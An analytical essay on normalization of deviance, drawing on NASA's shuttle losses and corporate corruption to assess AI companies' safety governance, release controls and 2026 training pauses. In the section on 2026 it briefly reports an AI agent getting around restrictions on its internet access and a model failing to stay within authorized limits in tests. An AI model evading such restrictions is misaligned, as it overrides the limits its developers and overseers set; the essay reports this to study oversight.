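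Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed the launch constraint on the seals and then waived it six times himself. Under the Board's plan, someone with no launch date to meet would have decided each time whether to waive it.

The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy. In the Navy's submarine-safety program, managers can't adjust a safety requirement without approval from both the people responsible for the requirement and the people who check compliance. The Navy also uses the loss of two submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, to train staff. NASA had not used its own accidents to teach new engineers or future managers.

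The clearest numbers on independent checking come from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies rockets before Air Force launches. It follows each rocket from design requirements to launch and has its own laboratories, so it doesn't need to rely on the builder's analysis. About 2.9% of the launches it verified failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches, and the Board credits the checking for the lower rate.

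A fivefold difference is large, but the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways, such as how well tested the designs were and how much the customer would pay for reliability. The Board also picked its examples because they were successful, so we can't tell from them how many organizations had an independent authority and failed anyway.

NASA's later record doesn't show whether normalization stopped. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss, but even if the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two-thirds ((1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68).

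### Why insiders struggle to correct it

NASA's managers thought the foam was harmless. In the companies Ashforth and Anand describe, people have also learned reasons to ignore their doubts. Each of the three processes can also restore the other two. Suppose an honest manager takes over the pharmacy that billed Medicare twice for every tenth claim. The clerk keeps duplicating claims because nobody has told her to stop. If the manager stops her but keeps a revenue target that depends on the extra payments, someone will look for another way to meet it. If he fires everyone in one office, veterans from the next office may teach the new hires the old practices.

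Removing the people involved is therefore not enough to stop normalization. *All quotes from Blake Ashforth’s*, on organism.earth, reproduces a passage in which Ashforth and Anand write that "only systemic responses can reverse systemic normalization." The Board similarly warned that NASA couldn't solve its problems with resignations and transfers, which make it look as if the organization has dealt with the cause when it has only replaced some people.

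Ashforth and Anand prefer prevention. They recommend holding people responsible for how they meet a target as well as whether they meet it, and letting staff report bad practices to an independent ombudsman. But Anand told the University of Arkansas that some executives write ethics codes to stop employees from cheating the company and neglect wrongdoing done on its behalf. An AI company could make the same mistake by protecting its secrets more strictly than it reviews its release decisions.

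The model also suggests that outsiders can help because they haven't approved the earlier steps, so they can object to the next one without admitting a mistake. They also haven't learned which questions sound naive. At General Electric, a written policy failed to stop price fixing, but some executives in the industry agreed to testify soon after a court jailed businessmen in an unrelated case.

The threat of prison would have helped less at NASA, because people there thought they were being careful. An outsider could have helped by asking for data on the flights without damaged seals, since including those flights made the effect of cold on the seals much clearer.

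Outsiders can learn the insiders' habits too. Boeing's regulator trusted the company after decades of working together, and Barkett and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that found the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers during certification of the 737 MAX. Being an outsider protects someone's judgment only if the people above them don't share the insiders' interests.

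New rules may also fail if people's idea of good work stays the same. Misangyi, Weaver and Elms (2008) argue that ending entrenched corruption requires both new habits and new ways for people to see themselves and their actions. In the warehouse, reposting the evacuation rule would probably help less than paying the bonus even when an alarm, real or false, delays a truck. A worker who evacuated would then be doing her job well, and her colleagues would have less reason to resent her.

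### Matching remedies to causes

Barkett and colleagues argue that adding rules probably won't be enough, because normalization can occur while everyone follows them. They recommend changes aimed at the four mechanisms they found in earlier accidents. The last column of this table is based partly on NASA's experience and partly on guesswork.

| Remedy | What it should interrupt | How the old pattern could return |
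| --- | --- | --- |
| New evidence of safety before each stage of a release | Treating past success as proof | Reviewers copy the evidence from the previous stage |
| Written answers to safety objections, with a route past the managers responsible for the release | Structural secrecy | Managers send a standard reply |
| Safety staff who can halt a release and don't report to the people shipping it | Production pressure | Executives cut the safety budget |
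| Anonymous incident reports that nobody is punished for making | Structural secrecy | Reports pile up, and nobody looks for trends |
| Outside investigators who publish their findings in full | Weak oversight | The company decides what investigators may see |

The first remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. Many companies release a product in stages, to more customers each time. If each stage begins automatically unless someone shows that the last one failed, the people urging caution have to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Barkett and colleagues want each stage to require positive evidence of safety. They also want the authority to halt a release and the authority to ship it to belong to different people.

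Another recommended safeguard is a premortem. Before a release, staff imagine that it has gone badly and write down a plausible chain of decisions that led there. This could expose a risk that everyone has accepted without saying so. But a team can also treat the exercise as a formality and list only the failures it has already decided to tolerate.

Some of these measures might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident. With a shared system for incident reports, the leaders responding in July could have learned about the message board that another team had seen in May, provided that someone was reading the reports. If executives had been required to give a formal written answer to the two employees who warned about monitoring, they would have had to explain why it was safe to continue or admit that they didn't know.

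Barkett and colleagues argue for the measures from the mechanisms and from examples in aviation, but they don't test whether the measures work. Their examples include the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents independently of the regulator, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous reports. Flying has become much safer over the decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is hard to say how much these two institutions contributed. Both existed long before the 737 MAX crashes and did not prevent them. Accident investigators can prevent a second disaster, but they usually start work after the first, which would be too late if the first were irreversible.

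The evidence is best for giving safety decisions to people who don't have to meet the schedule. Leaving those decisions to people who did have to meet it failed twice at NASA, and the Aerospace Corporation's figures give at least some support for separating the two roles. Written objections and premortems take so little effort that much weaker evidence is enough to justify trying them.

### What changed in 2026

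In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it paused further work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. That month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

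The shelved release is the strongest evidence against normalization because, after its own tests, OpenAI held back a product it had planned to sell. A pause after a public embarrassment would be weaker evidence, since that is the least one would expect. If OpenAI's staff had stopped caring about odd behavior in models, they would have been more likely to call this model's behavior a known limitation and release it.

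However, none of these decisions changed who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership had that power before the pauses and kept it afterwards, and OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Leaders who halt training can restart it a month later, when they might be under more pressure to do so. NASA had long stand-downs for wiring faults while it was still flying with foam strikes, which shows that an organization can pause for one hazard while tolerating another. The pauses show how the companies respond to alarming events, but a small anomaly that nobody outside has heard of would be a harder test.

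OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts was a less noticeable change, but it did shift some authority to the person on call. Doubt is now a reason to stop, and that person no longer has to persuade anyone that the danger is real. The rule covers only tests, and a similar rule for releases would be much more expensive to follow.

Anthropic had already given its board and oversight trust a veto over some risk reports. The veto is narrow, but it covers the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger rivals already pose, which is the argument a company is most likely to use to excuse itself.

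Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators, which Altman said OpenAI would match, could matter more in the long run. These evaluators could notice when a warning fails to reach the people who decide and compare this year's standards with last year's. But Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation and whose funding doesn't come from the developer. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

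Evaluators who work beside the staff may also come to think like them. The Board worried that quality inspectors at NASA would become too "familiar" with the programs they checked. Rotating the evaluators and letting them publish without the company's approval would help. If they can only advise, they could become like the safety representatives who attended the meetings about Columbia's wing but didn't challenge the conclusions.

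An auditor enforcing California's new state law, or New York's from January 2027, would check only whether a company had done what it promised. NASA's managers might well have passed such an audit, since they had followed the rules in the decisions Vaughan examined most closely. To catch normalization, an auditor would also have to check whether the rules had become weaker and, if so, whether the evidence justified the change. Even a limited audit would make it harder for a company to ignore its framework or reinterpret it after the fact.

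By December, the companies had made more proposals than binding changes. OpenAI apparently still hadn't published its rewritten safety framework at the end of November. OpenAI's proposal to make every leading developer demonstrate adequate safeguards would rightly put the burden of proof on developers, but the company could argue that it shouldn't have to do this before the others.

### Can one company drop the race story?

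A company can't eliminate competition, but it can decide at which stage its reviews take competitors into account. Suppose a technician at the warehouse decides whether an alarm is false without ever hearing about the competing depot across the road. The manager can still keep the crew working to avoid losing customers, but he would have to overrule a written finding that the leak may be real, and everyone would know that he had.

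An AI company could separate the two questions in the same way without waiting for anyone else. Its safety staff would judge how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are adequate, without mentioning competitors. Executives could then argue, in a signed statement, that a rival's behavior justifies going ahead anyway. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group currently considers the two questions together.

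This would stop the race from distorting estimates of the danger, but pausing would still set a company back. If AI capability doubles every year, a two-week pause leaves the company about 3% behind where it would have been (2^(2/52) ≈ 1.03). If capability doubles every month, the same pause puts it behind by a factor of about 1.4. Short delays therefore matter little while progress is slow, but much more once AI is speeding up AI research, which is when the company may need them most.

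Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier," proposes embedding evaluators, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic would take only the first step alone. The essay therefore accepts the race story's premise that no company can safely slow down very much alone. But it rejects the conclusion that companies must go faster, because it treats the pace as something rivals can negotiate.

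Even if a company stopped mentioning the race, competition would still affect its budget. If it loses customers to a competitor, its executives will look for savings, and NASA's leaders found theirs partly by cutting safety staff. Outside funding for evaluators, or a legal minimum that applies to every developer, would give some protection, but a single company can't provide either.
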